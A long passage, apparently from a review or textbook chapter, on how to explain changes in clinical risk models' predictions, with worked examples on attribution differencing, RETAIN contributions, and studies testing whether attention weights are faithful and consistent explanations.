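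Because the formula subtracts the highest earlier weight, it can miss a relapse. If a patient's heart rate was 140 yesterday, 90 at the review and 130 now, the 130 gets no credit unless it has a higher weight than the 140. Hardt and colleagues mention subtracting the weight of the most recent earlier result instead, which would fix this case. Either version can miss a change that stays within one range, since every value in a range has the same weight.

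In one of their cases, the risk of a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent. The differenced odds ratio selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100 percent. The oxygen level had also been 100 percent before, so it should have scored no more than zero. It may have been selected only because few other tests scored higher.

Integrated gradients with the carried-forward reference selected low urine output, a diastolic pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74. The two pressures had been 72 and 95 for hours. Neither new value would necessarily require emergency treatment on its own, but together they showed a clear fall for this patient. A statistic computed across all patients can easily miss such a fall. But this is only one case, and the team used a separate model to raise the alerts, so the explanations may not reflect why the alerts were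 raised.

Hardt and colleagues also tried giving each new result the whole change in risk when it arrived. These numbers always add up to the total change in the prediction. But in the pressure and lactate model, whichever result arrived last would get 0.45 and the other only 0.05, so the explanation could depend on how fast the laboratory works.

### The Delta-XAI wrapper

Kim and colleagues explain the prediction change directly. Their wrapper is a new function whose output is the risk at the later time minus the risk at the earlier time:

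$$g(X_{T_1-W+1:T_2}) = f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1})$$

Here $f$ is the risk model, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two times, and $W$ is the length of the lookback window. The input to $g$ covers both windows, so if the window is 48 hours and the two times are one hour apart, the input has 49 rows. Most attribution methods that can explain $f$ can also explain $g$ without retraining the model. Kim and colleagues used 14 methods to explain prediction changes and had to modify only four.

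Explaining each score separately and subtracting one explanation from the other would be less work. In general, this is valid only if the attribution method is linear, meaning that its attributions for the difference between two functions equal the difference between its attributions for each. The risk model doesn't have to be linear. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet this condition if both explanations use the same fixed reference.

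Subtraction can fail even in a simple case. Suppose the risk score is 0.02 times the latest reading plus 0.01 times the previous one, and a patient's readings are 5, 10 and 20. The score is 0.25 after the reading of 10 and 0.50 after the reading of 20. A method that reports each reading's share of the score gives the latest reading 80 percent and the previous one 20 percent both times. Subtracting the earlier shares from the later ones gives +80 points for the 20, −60 for the 10 and −20 for the 5, which add up to zero even though the risk doubled. Subtracting attention weights always has this problem, because each set of weights adds up to 1.

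Kim and colleagues tested subtraction with Dynamask, a method that learns a mask marking the important cells. They forward-filled the 50 highest-ranked cells one after another and added up how far the prediction change moved. The total, multiplied by 1,000, was 0.14 with subtraction and 11.72 with the wrapper, so the cells ranked highest with subtraction had almost no effect on the prediction change. Dynamask was still inaccurate when the wrapper gave it the right function to explain, as its attributions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the effects of removing cells.

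### New, shared and departed measurements

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are also complete, meaning that their attributions add up exactly to the score minus the score of the reference. For methods that are both linear and complete, with a fixed reference, Kim and colleagues prove a decomposition theorem:

$$f(T_2) - f(T_1) = \sum_{\text{new}} \phi_2 + \sum_{\text{shared}} (\phi_2 - \phi_1) - \sum_{\text{departed}} \phi_1$$

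$f(T_1)$ and $f(T_2)$ are short for the two risk scores, and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the attributions for them. New data arrived after $T_1$, shared data is in both windows, and departed data had left the window by $T_2$. The proof is short. By completeness, the $\phi_2$ values add up to the later score minus the reference's score, and the $\phi_1$ values to the earlier score minus the same reference's score. Subtracting cancels the reference, and sorting the cells into three groups gives the formula. (SWING, Kim and colleagues' own method, uses past windows as references and needs extra steps to keep the total exact.)

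With a reference of zero, the three readings give:

| Reading | Contribution to the 0.25 score | Contribution to the 0.50 score | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (new) | none | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 10 (shared) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5 (departed) | 0.05 | none | −0.05 |

The contributions to the change add up to 0.25, as they should. The −0.10 arises because the reading of 10 lost half its weight when it was no longer the latest, not because it protected the patient. In other models, the shared part can also include clinically important effects, such as a lactate result counting for more once blood pressure has fallen. The theorem does not separate these from the effect of a reading getting older.

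Data that leave the window can outweigh the other parts of the change. If the earliest reading had been 70 instead of 5, the score would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.50, and the three parts would be +0.40, −0.10 and −0.70. The current window would still contain 10 and 20, so an ordinary explanation of the 0.50 would be the same in both cases. Time restriction would also give +0.40 in both, although the risk rose in the original case and fell in this one. The score fell only because the 70 dropped out of the window, even though the latest reading doubled, and a doctor should know this before being reassured by the lower score.

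The three parts also depend on the reference. With a reference of 10 for both positions, the parts for the original readings become +0.20, 0 and +0.05. The reading that left the window now raises the risk because it was below the reference.

A reading that never changes can also get credit. With three readings of 10 and a reference of zero, the parts are +0.20, −0.10 and −0.10. Forward filling makes this common, because copies of old laboratory results keep entering the window as new data. Adding the three parts for each variable solves the problem in this example, since the total is zero. These totals can depend on the reference only if the model has interactions.

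The subtraction must also match measurements by when they were taken. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, a paper on data-center monitoring, that subtracting two heat maps row by row mixes different observation times. In the example, this would subtract the attribution of the 10 from that of the 20, because each was the latest reading in its window. The result would be +0.20 for the latest row and +0.05 for the previous one. These also add up to 0.25, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

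## Explaining a prediction with attention weights

A model with attention computes a positive weight for every position in the record each time it makes a prediction, so a heat map of the weights requires no extra computation. Jin and colleagues class attention as an attribution method and name RETAIN as one that keeps a model's accuracy while producing good explanations. But an attention weight measures only how much the model draws on a position, which is not enough to determine how much a measurement contributed to the prediction.

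### From scores to a prediction

In the simplest design, a recurrent network first works through the record and produces a state $h_j$ for each time $j$. The model then takes four steps:

1. A small network gives each time a score $e_j$, which can be any number.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: $\alpha_j = e^{e_j} / \sum_k e^{e_k}$.
3. The model averages the states with these weights: $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$.
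4. A last layer computes the total evidence, $w \cdot c + b$, and converts it into a probability.

For two time points with scores of 0.85 and 0, the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The total evidence is $0.7\,(w \cdot h_1) + 0.3\,(w \cdot h_2) + b$, so each time point contributes its weight multiplied by $w \cdot h_i$, which depends on its state. If these terms are 0.2 and 1.0, the contributions are 0.14 and 0.30, so the second time point contributes more than twice as much as the first, even though it has less than a third of the attention. If the second term were −1.0, the second time point would lower the predicted risk, but the heat map would look the same because attention weights are never negative.

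Multiplying by the term fixes this, but the result still belongs to a state, not to the measurement taken at that time. Suppose a toy network starts from zero, and each new state is half the previous state plus half the new reading. Readings of 8, 2 and 2 then give states of 4, 3 and 2.5. If the model puts all its attention on the last state, the heat map marks only the latest hour. But the first reading contributes 1.0 to that state, the second 0.5 and the third 1.0, so the first reading counts as much as the last even though its hour has a weight of zero.

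In an LSTM, the gates make these shares much harder to recover. Some networks process the record in both directions, so a state can also contain information from later measurements.

### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN to avoid this mixing. It uses recurrent networks to compute the weights but not the content being weighted.

The input for each visit is a list $x_j$ of zeros and ones, one for each medical code (a diagnosis, drug or procedure). A linear embedding turns it into a shorter list of numbers:

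$$v_j = W_{emb}\, x_j$$

Each code has its own column in $W_{emb}$, and $v_j$ is the sum of the columns for the codes recorded at visit $j$. It includes nothing from other visits.

Two recurrent networks then run over the embeddings backwards, from the latest visit to the first. One produces a score for each visit, and softmax turns the scores into the visit weights $\alpha_j$. The other produces the variable weights $\beta_j$, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 with one entry for each entry of $v_j$. The model combines them and makes its prediction:

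$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \text{risk} = \sigma(Wc + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the total evidence into a probability.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward order to how a doctor reads a chart, starting with the present and working back. Running the networks backwards also lets a new visit change how much the old ones count. If they ran forwards, the first visit would get the same score and the same $\beta$ at every prediction.

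Since $v_j$ is a plain sum over codes, the total evidence splits into one contribution for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k])\, x_{j,k}$$

$W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$. For example, suppose a code's column is (2, −1), the visit's $\beta$ is (0.5, 0.1), $W$ is (1, 1) and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Multiplying the column by $\beta$ element by element gives (1.0, −0.1). Applying $W$ adds these up to 0.9, and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives a contribution of 0.27. Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative, so they show whether a code raises or lowers the prediction.

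The contributions are also complete in the sense that they add up exactly to the difference between the patient's total evidence and that of a record with no codes, which has embeddings of zero and total evidence of $b$. They don't add up to the probability, which the model calculates from the total evidence.

The 2016 study used records of 14.4 million visits by 263,683 patients at Sutter Health, a Californian health system. The main task was to predict a diagnosis of heart failure from codes from the previous 18 months, for 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN had an area under the ROC curve of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression on counts of codes. RETAIN's extra structure therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on this task.

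RETAIN has since fallen behind newer models. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, compared them on a public dataset from Stanford. For predicting admission to intensive care, RETAIN scored 0.65, their own Transformer 0.80 and an earlier Transformer 0.84. Both Transformers had first been trained on data from millions of other patients, so these scores give little evidence of how much accuracy RETAIN loses because of its readable design.

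### What the contribution formula leaves out

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the formula treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed. But the model computes both from the same record, so changing a code also changes the weights.

In the earlier example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on terms of 0.2 and 1.0 give a total of 0.44. If a change at the second visit lowers its term to 0.8 but raises its weight to 0.6, the total rises to 0.56, with 0.08 from the first visit and 0.48 from the second. With the weights held fixed, the formula gives a total of 0.38, which is a fall instead of a rise.

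An example in the RETAIN paper has the same problem in a milder form. A patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and coronary disease, and the model predicted a 24.7 percent risk of heart failure. When the researchers added two drugs for the irregular heartbeat to the record, the predicted risk fell to 21.7 percent. The drugs had negative contributions, but the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, even though those codes had not changed. Some of the drugs' effect therefore appeared as a change in the diagnoses' contributions.

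Choi and colleagues say the lower risk suggests that proper medication helps. Editing one record given to a network trained on past patients is weak evidence for that.

They also reversed the order of the visits, which lowered the predicted risk to 9.0 percent. The embeddings are the same in either order, so the change came entirely from the attention weights. RETAIN does use the order of events, but the contributions it calculates for individual codes don't show the effect of order separately.

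Joint effects are where this matters most. Leaving aside the conversion to a probability, the invented model of pressure and lactate can be written in two ways:

$$0.10 + (0.05 + 0.40b)\,a + 0.05\,b \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.10 + 0.05\,a + (0.05 + 0.40a)\,b$$

The brackets act as attention weights that depend on the record. Both versions give every patient the same risk. For the patient whose pressure fell and whose lactate rose, fixing the brackets in the first version attributes 0.45 to pressure and 0.05 to lactate, while the second version gives the reverse. Both sets add up to the 0.50 rise, so checking the total wouldn't help to choose between them. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would attribute 0.25 to each measurement in either version, because they depend only on the model's outputs.

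In RETAIN, the $\beta$ for a visit depends on that visit and later ones. If a late event increases an earlier event's contribution by changing the earlier visit's $\beta$, the increase is credited to the earlier event. A clinician who wants to know what has just changed would probably prefer to see it credited to the late event.

### Attention maps in intensive care

*RAIM* (Xu, Biswal and colleagues, 2018) applies attention to 12 hours of bedside monitoring data, made up of heart tracings and seven vital signs. The model computes one set of weights for the hours and another for the channels, and multiplies them to get a weight for each channel at each hour. Within any one prediction, the channels therefore rank in the same order at every hour, so blood pressure could not have the highest weight at hour 3 and breathing rate the highest at hour 9. The final version also allows attention only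 near a laboratory test or the start of a treatment. It predicted death within 24 hours with an area under the ROC curve of 0.902, against 0.882 for a similar network with ordinary attention.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk score rose from 0.49 to 0.72 over 12 hours and who died in the thirteenth hour. The attention map has high weights on several channels at hour 4, when clinicians began their first intervention, and again two hours before death. They cite the match between the weights at hour 4 and the clinicians' decision to intervene as support for the method. I would discount this match heavily if the map were the only evidence, because the design steers attention toward interventions.

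The weights also don't say what changed at hour 4, or whether it raised the risk.

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) avoided the mixing problem in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* by weighting the measurements themselves before they enter an LSTM. They used 56,841 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, each with one row per day for up to 14 days. The model predicted next-day sepsis with an area under the ROC curve of 0.876.

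Their softmax runs over the days separately for each variable, so each variable's weights add up to 1 over the stay, even if the LSTM then makes no use of that variable. Readers can use the map to compare two days for the same variable, but it is a poor guide to whether temperature mattered more than platelets.

The attention maps often highlighted treatments. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had a high weight in the days before one patient's sepsis, and nitroglycerin had a high weight on the day of another patient's heart attack. Kaji and colleagues warn that a model built on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them". The maps were useful because they at least raised the suspicion that the model was doing this.

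They also acknowledge that the weights have no direction, which weakens their own interpretations. They suggest that two drugs that lower blood pressure had high weights because doctors often use them in patients whose pressure is already low from sepsis, which would be odd practice. For the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest that doctors withhold it in severe infections. A high weight for any of the three drugs could fit either explanation, that doctors often use the drug in these patients or that they withhold it.

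### Many heads and layers

Transformers use attention throughout the network. Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Attend and Diagnose*, built the first model for clinical time series that relied on attention without a recurrent network. Such a model computes a query, a key and a value for each position (three lists of numbers), and matches queries with keys to weight the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

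$Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d$ is the length of a key. Song and colleagues run eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and stack several layers. They also mask later times, so that each position draws only on earlier ones.

With 48 hourly rows and eight heads, a layer without masking has 48 × 48 × 8 = 18,432 weights. To draw a heat map with one number per hour, somebody has to choose a layer, a way to combine the heads, and which position's weights to display. The simple design didn't require these choices. From the second layer on, each position already holds a mixture of others, so this model has the same problem as the toy network. Because the model blends all the variables in a row before the first attention layer, none of its attention weights applies to lactate or blood pressure alone.

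*On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues, 2023) addresses the last point by grouping variables by organ and giving each variable and each group its own attention weight. In a model of respiratory failure on HiRID, the lung group had very high weights on average. Within that group, the oxygen supplied to the patient and the oxygen saturation of the blood had the highest weights. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the definition of respiratory failure makes both highly predictive.

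They also plotted the weights over time for individual patients, which comes closer to explaining a change. Attention was mostly on the lungs at admission, then spread across the organs, and returned to the lungs as failure became more likely. Kuznetsova and colleagues accept that attention may not be a perfect explanation, and suggest using it to direct clinicians to areas that need care. Attention also improved accuracy, which is a good reason to build it into a model even if nobody looks at the weights. Replacing it with a plain average of the organ groups lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for circulatory failure from 40.6 to 38.7.

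Some recent papers still present attention weights as an explanation. *HyMaTE* (Mottalib, Phan and Beheshti, 2025) describes an 82-year-old man who died on his fourth day in intensive care. The model had predicted a 0.935 probability of death, and the weights were higher at times when staff had recorded his mean arterial pressure. The paper cites earlier research linking fluctuating pressure to death, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test whether it is faithful. The weights are computed after several layers have mixed information from different events, so a high weight at a pressure reading could reflect information from elsewhere in the record. The example also doesn't show whether the pressure readings raised or lowered his predicted risk.

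*EHR2Path* (2025) describes a model that forecasts the next hour of a patient's record from eight summary positions. Its heat maps show which parts of the record those positions attend to most, and these parts often reappear in the forecast. According to the paper, training encourages this overlap. Some overlap would also arise by chance, because common vital signs appear in nearly every hour of an intensive-care record.

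Three papers from 2026 explain Transformers with methods that take more work than reading the attention weights, which were available in each case. Du and colleagues object that the attention scores in an earlier model of health records don't connect features to patient outcomes, and they use integrated gradients instead. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train a second Transformer to imitate the one being explained and apply Shapley values to the imitation, so the explanation is useful only as far as the two models work alike. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examines a model trained on 5.1 million diagnoses. It notes that the model's representation of each event can include information from elsewhere in the history, and it breaks these representations down into simpler features.

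### Attention and a prediction change

Attention weights and risk scores can change independently. If two times have terms of 0.5 each, the weighted total is 0.5 however the model divides its attention, so the heat map can change completely while the risk stays the same. If the attention scores instead stay fixed, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, raising the first term from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.42 to the total without changing the map.

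RETAIN's contributions do better, because subtracting the earlier ones from the later ones gives the exact change in total evidence. They can still point to the wrong event. In this example, a third visit arrives whose own codes add nothing, but which makes the model draw more on the second visit:

| Visit | Term | Weight before | Weight after | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
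| Second | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| Third (new) | 0 | none | 0.2 | 0 |

The total rises from 0.44 to 0.64, and the explanation attributes the whole increase to old visits. Those visits have not changed, and without the third visit the total would still be 0.44. Restricting credit to new information, as Hardt and colleagues do, would make the explanation worse here, because the only new visit has a contribution of zero.

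Attention weights can suggest what to test. If attention shifts toward the lungs between two predictions, the model may be drawing on different data, and an engineer can check this by altering the lung measurements and running the model again. In the example above, running the model once more without the third visit would be enough to attribute the whole rise of 0.20 to that visit. Some methods also combine the weights with gradients to show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. How far to trust what the weights suggest depends on how reliable they are, which researchers have tested directly.

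## Testing whether attention weights give consistent explanations

Tonekaboni and colleagues doubted attention because earlier work had found its explanations inconsistent, but "inconsistent" can mean several things. Attention weights may differ from other attributions for the same prediction, very different weights may produce the same prediction, or two models trained in the same way may distribute their weights differently. A model can fail one of these tests and pass the others, and not every failure is a reason to distrust a heat map of its attention weights.

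Much of the evidence comes from text classifiers. Most of them process clinical notes or movie reviews using a recurrent network with one attention layer on top. This is the simple design from the previous section, except that each step is a word instead of an hour.

### Agreement with other attributions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out measure is how far the output moves without the word. They ranked the words in each document by attention and by each measure, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

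$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. A τ of 0.40 means that 70 percent of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the model had to detect whether the patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes. In the other, it had to tell chronic anemia from acute anemia. The summaries averaged 1,858 words in the diabetes task and 2,188 in the anemia task.

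| Predicted class | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Acute anemia | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Chronic anemia | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Negative movie review | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Newsgroup post about baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

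Attention did relatively well on the clinical tasks. Across all the tasks, the average τ between the LSTM's attention weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49.

The last column shows results for a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Attention weights and the gradient measure agree much more in this model, which is consistent with the mixing problem described earlier. In an LSTM, an attention weight applies to a state that also contains information from other words, while the gradient measure applies to the word itself.

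Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth. But those two measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. *Order in the Court* (2021) compares several explanation methods and reports that they are prone to disagree in general.

Kendall's τ is also a harsh measure for long documents. A summary of 1,858 words has 1.7 million pairs, and most of them pair words that hardly affect the prediction. Two methods could agree on the ten most important words and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient measure, so, like RETAIN's contribution formula, it leaves out the effect a word has by changing the weights.

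Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison on two datasets of patient records. They used notes in MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. They used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip surgery and after knee surgery. Across these five tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 with an LSTM and 0.55 to 0.89 without a recurrent network, similar to the earlier results.

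Attention did make the LSTM more accurate. For death within a year, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.74 to 0.83. Logistic regression on the words in the notes scored 0.82, so attention mostly brought the LSTM up to the level of a much simpler model.

### Different weights, same prediction

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. They searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the original heat map highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either set.

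This can happen for a purely arithmetical reason. If two hidden states are equal, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same sum:

$$\alpha_1 h + \alpha_2 h = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,h = h$$

Hidden states at different times in a patient's record can easily be almost equal. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 3 a.m. and little changes over the next three hours. A recurrent network may carry much the same state from hour to hour, so moving the attention from 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. would change the heat map but hardly change the predicted risk. Attention would fail this test, even though the prediction depends on the same fall in pressure in both cases.

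Different weights can give the same total evidence even when the states differ. If three time points have terms of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, putting all the weight on the second gives a total of 0.6, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. A document with 1,858 words has 1,858 weights, which only have to be non-negative, add up to 1 and keep the total evidence roughly the same. Converting the evidence to a probability lets the weights vary even more. Doubling the total evidence from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995, which is within the 0.01 limit.

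Jain and Wallace regard positive diabetes predictions as an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved them, though it found such weights easily when the model predicted no diabetes. They suggest that a few words in the summary are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction drops if the model attends to something else. A risk score that depends on one or two clearly abnormal results might behave in the same way.

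In the clinical-notes study, changing the attention weights did not change the prediction in a large majority of cases. Jain and colleagues then set the attention weights in the trained LSTM from the absolute values of each word's coefficient in a logistic regression. The area under the ROC curve for death within a year fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and for knee complications it rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The largest drop was for the 25 conditions, from 0.86 to 0.81. An LSTM trained with these weights from the start scored 0.82 for death. The network benefits from a sensible set of weights, but weights from a separate linear model work nearly as well as its own and can produce a very different heat map.

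### What a fair adversary must do

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. In a trained model, the attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and chose new weights separately for each document, so they never showed that any model would produce those weights.

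A fair adversary, on this view, is a complete model that computes its own weights for every document. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models to match the original's predictions while moving their attention as far away as possible:

$$\text{loss} = |\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b| - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are their attention weights, KL measures how different the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adversary's training favors a larger difference. The reported results use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

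Wiegreffe and Pinter found fair adversaries for both clinical tasks. On diabetes, one had a divergence of 0.41 from the original weights with the same F1 score, 0.775 (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right). On anemia, another had a divergence of 0.48 and an F1 score of 0.942, compared with 0.938 for the original. Models trained only to copy the predictions, with no reward for moving the attention, diverged by 0.10 on diabetes and 0.06 on anemia. Increasing the divergence on diabetes to 0.65 lowered the F1 score to 0.690. The original objection was therefore exaggerated but not wrong, and they say their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true explanation from attention.

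They also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one. Jain and Wallace answer that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. Showing a doctor only one loses little if the weight could equally well be placed on any of three hours after the same fall in pressure, but it would be misleading if the weight could be placed on either the lungs or the kidneys.

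Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's other experiments are easy to repeat. In the first, they fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally, and retrained the model. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. They argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and so dropped the news tasks from the rest of the study.

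In the second, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbors and has to use a preset set of weights. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

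The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were mostly of little help, except on the anemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain this exception partly by the adversary's weights having stayed closer to the LSTM's on that task.

This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary. But it measures how useful the weights are for the task, not whether the LSTM relied on the highlighted words. The logistic regression's weights were also useful for the task, even though they came from outside the network.

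### Retraining the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The attention weights hardly changed between models on short movie-review sentences, but they changed a lot on summaries of patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace's altered weights were therefore less remarkable than they looked, since ordinary retraining moves the weights anyway. That is a fair point about the altered weights, but the variation also means that heat maps for those patients would not be consistent from one training run to the next.

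In the largest retraining study, *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM on clinical time series, starting from random weights. The two tasks were predicting death and sorting patients into groups by severity. The attention scores for individual patients were significantly inconsistent across the 1,000 models. Yadav and Subbian also inspected the weight distributions visually and found that high weights did not consistently fall on the same measurements at the same times. They conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions based on time series.

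In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured the consistency of attention weights in a simpler setting, without time series. They trained models to detect diabetes from 127 survey variables for 33,065 people in Korea, training each model ten times on overlapping parts of the data. All the models were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.948 to 0.976. Yet for two models with ordinary attention, the average correlation between the weights from different runs was only 0.01 and 0.1.

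Two other models treated the attention weights as uncertain quantities, and their correlations were 0.99 and 0.66. But their weights were almost equal, scoring 0.01 on a concentration index where 127 equal weights would score 0.008. The team deliberately included fasting blood glucose because it is a strong sign of diabetes, yet it was not among the top six variables for any of the four models. A stable explanation can therefore still miss an obvious predictor. The data preparation may be partly responsible. The team entered missing values as 99,999 and scaled everything else to between 0 and 1, so a variable's weight could have depended heavily on how often it was missing.

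These results don't establish that attention weights misdescribe the models, because retrained models may reach the same predictions in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

Suppose that heart rate and breathing rate always rise together in the training data. Let $h$ and $r$ be the size of each rise, from 0 to 1. One training run might produce the first of these models and another run the second:

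$$\text{risk} = 0.10 + 0.40h \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{risk} = 0.10 + 0.40r$$

For any ordinary patient, the two models give the same risk score. A faithful attribution would give all the credit to heart rate in the first model and to breathing rate in the second. The heat maps differ because the models use different vital signs, which can be confirmed by raising the heart rate alone, since this changes the risk in only one model.

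The invented model of pressure and lactate shows the opposite case, an unstable explanation of a stable model. Its two versions give the same risk for every possible record, but attention-based contributions assign most of the rise in risk to pressure in one version and to lactate in the other. Integrated gradients would give the same result for both versions.

A study of attention weights alone can't distinguish these cases. It also needs a second attribution method, applied to the same retrained models, that measures how the output responds to changes in the inputs. If these attributions agree across models but the attention weights don't, the inconsistency probably comes from attention. If both vary across models, the models may rely on different evidence, or both methods may be noisy. Altering some records in the same way for every model and comparing the changes in risk scores can help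 separate these two explanations.

Yadav and Subbian found unstable gradient, Shapley and removal maps for two HiRID patients, which is a reason not to assume that the alternatives to attention are stable. But the maps came from different moments rather than different trained models, so they don't provide this control.

### Does attention pick out measurements that matter?

Another way to judge attention is to remove the inputs it highlights and measure how much the prediction changes. This tests faithfulness within one model and needs no retraining.

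Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, tested whether attention weights give consistent explanations of mortality predictions for patients with hemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). They used 614 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, discarding most of the survivors so that half the stays ended in death. Their Transformer used seven vital signs over 24 hours and 196 other features, such as age and summaries of laboratory results. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.849, compared with 0.822 for logistic regression.

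They replaced the highest-ranked features with random values, where a larger fall in performance is better, and then did the same for the lowest-ranked features, where a smaller fall is better. They compared attention with SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values:

| Fall after replacing features in the Transformer | Attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked: area under the ROC curve | 0.36 | 0.40 |
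| Highest-ranked: area under the precision-recall curve | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Highest-ranked: predicted probability | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Lowest-ranked: area under the ROC curve | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Lowest-ranked: area under the precision-recall curve | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Lowest-ranked: predicted probability | 0.00 | 0.07 |

SHAP was better at finding the important features on two of the three measures, and attention was better at finding the unimportant ones on all three. Feng and colleagues claim a clearer advantage for attention, but they base it on SHAP scores for the logistic regression and an LSTM. That comparison confuses the effect of the explanation method with that of the model, because removing the same input affects some models more than others. Even in that comparison, removing the features SHAP identified as important for the logistic regression lowered the predicted probability by 0.40,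 more than removing those identified by attention.

Attention did fairly well here, perhaps because of how the model is built. Each of the 196 features goes through its own small network before the attention layer that produces the scores, so each weight corresponds to one feature. Jain and Wallace found high agreement between attention weights and gradients in a similar design. The vital signs go through a Transformer first, so their weights are harder to interpret.

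### Weighting attention by its gradient

Raw attention weights don't show whether an input raises or lowers the score for an outcome, and they don't reflect what the model does with the information afterwards. Multiplying each weight by its gradient addresses both problems. The gradient is how much the outcome's score would change if that weight increased slightly.

In the simple design with one attention layer, the gradient of the total evidence with respect to each attention weight is that time point's term, $w \cdot h_i$. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives exactly the contributions calculated in the previous section, including whether they raise or lower the risk.

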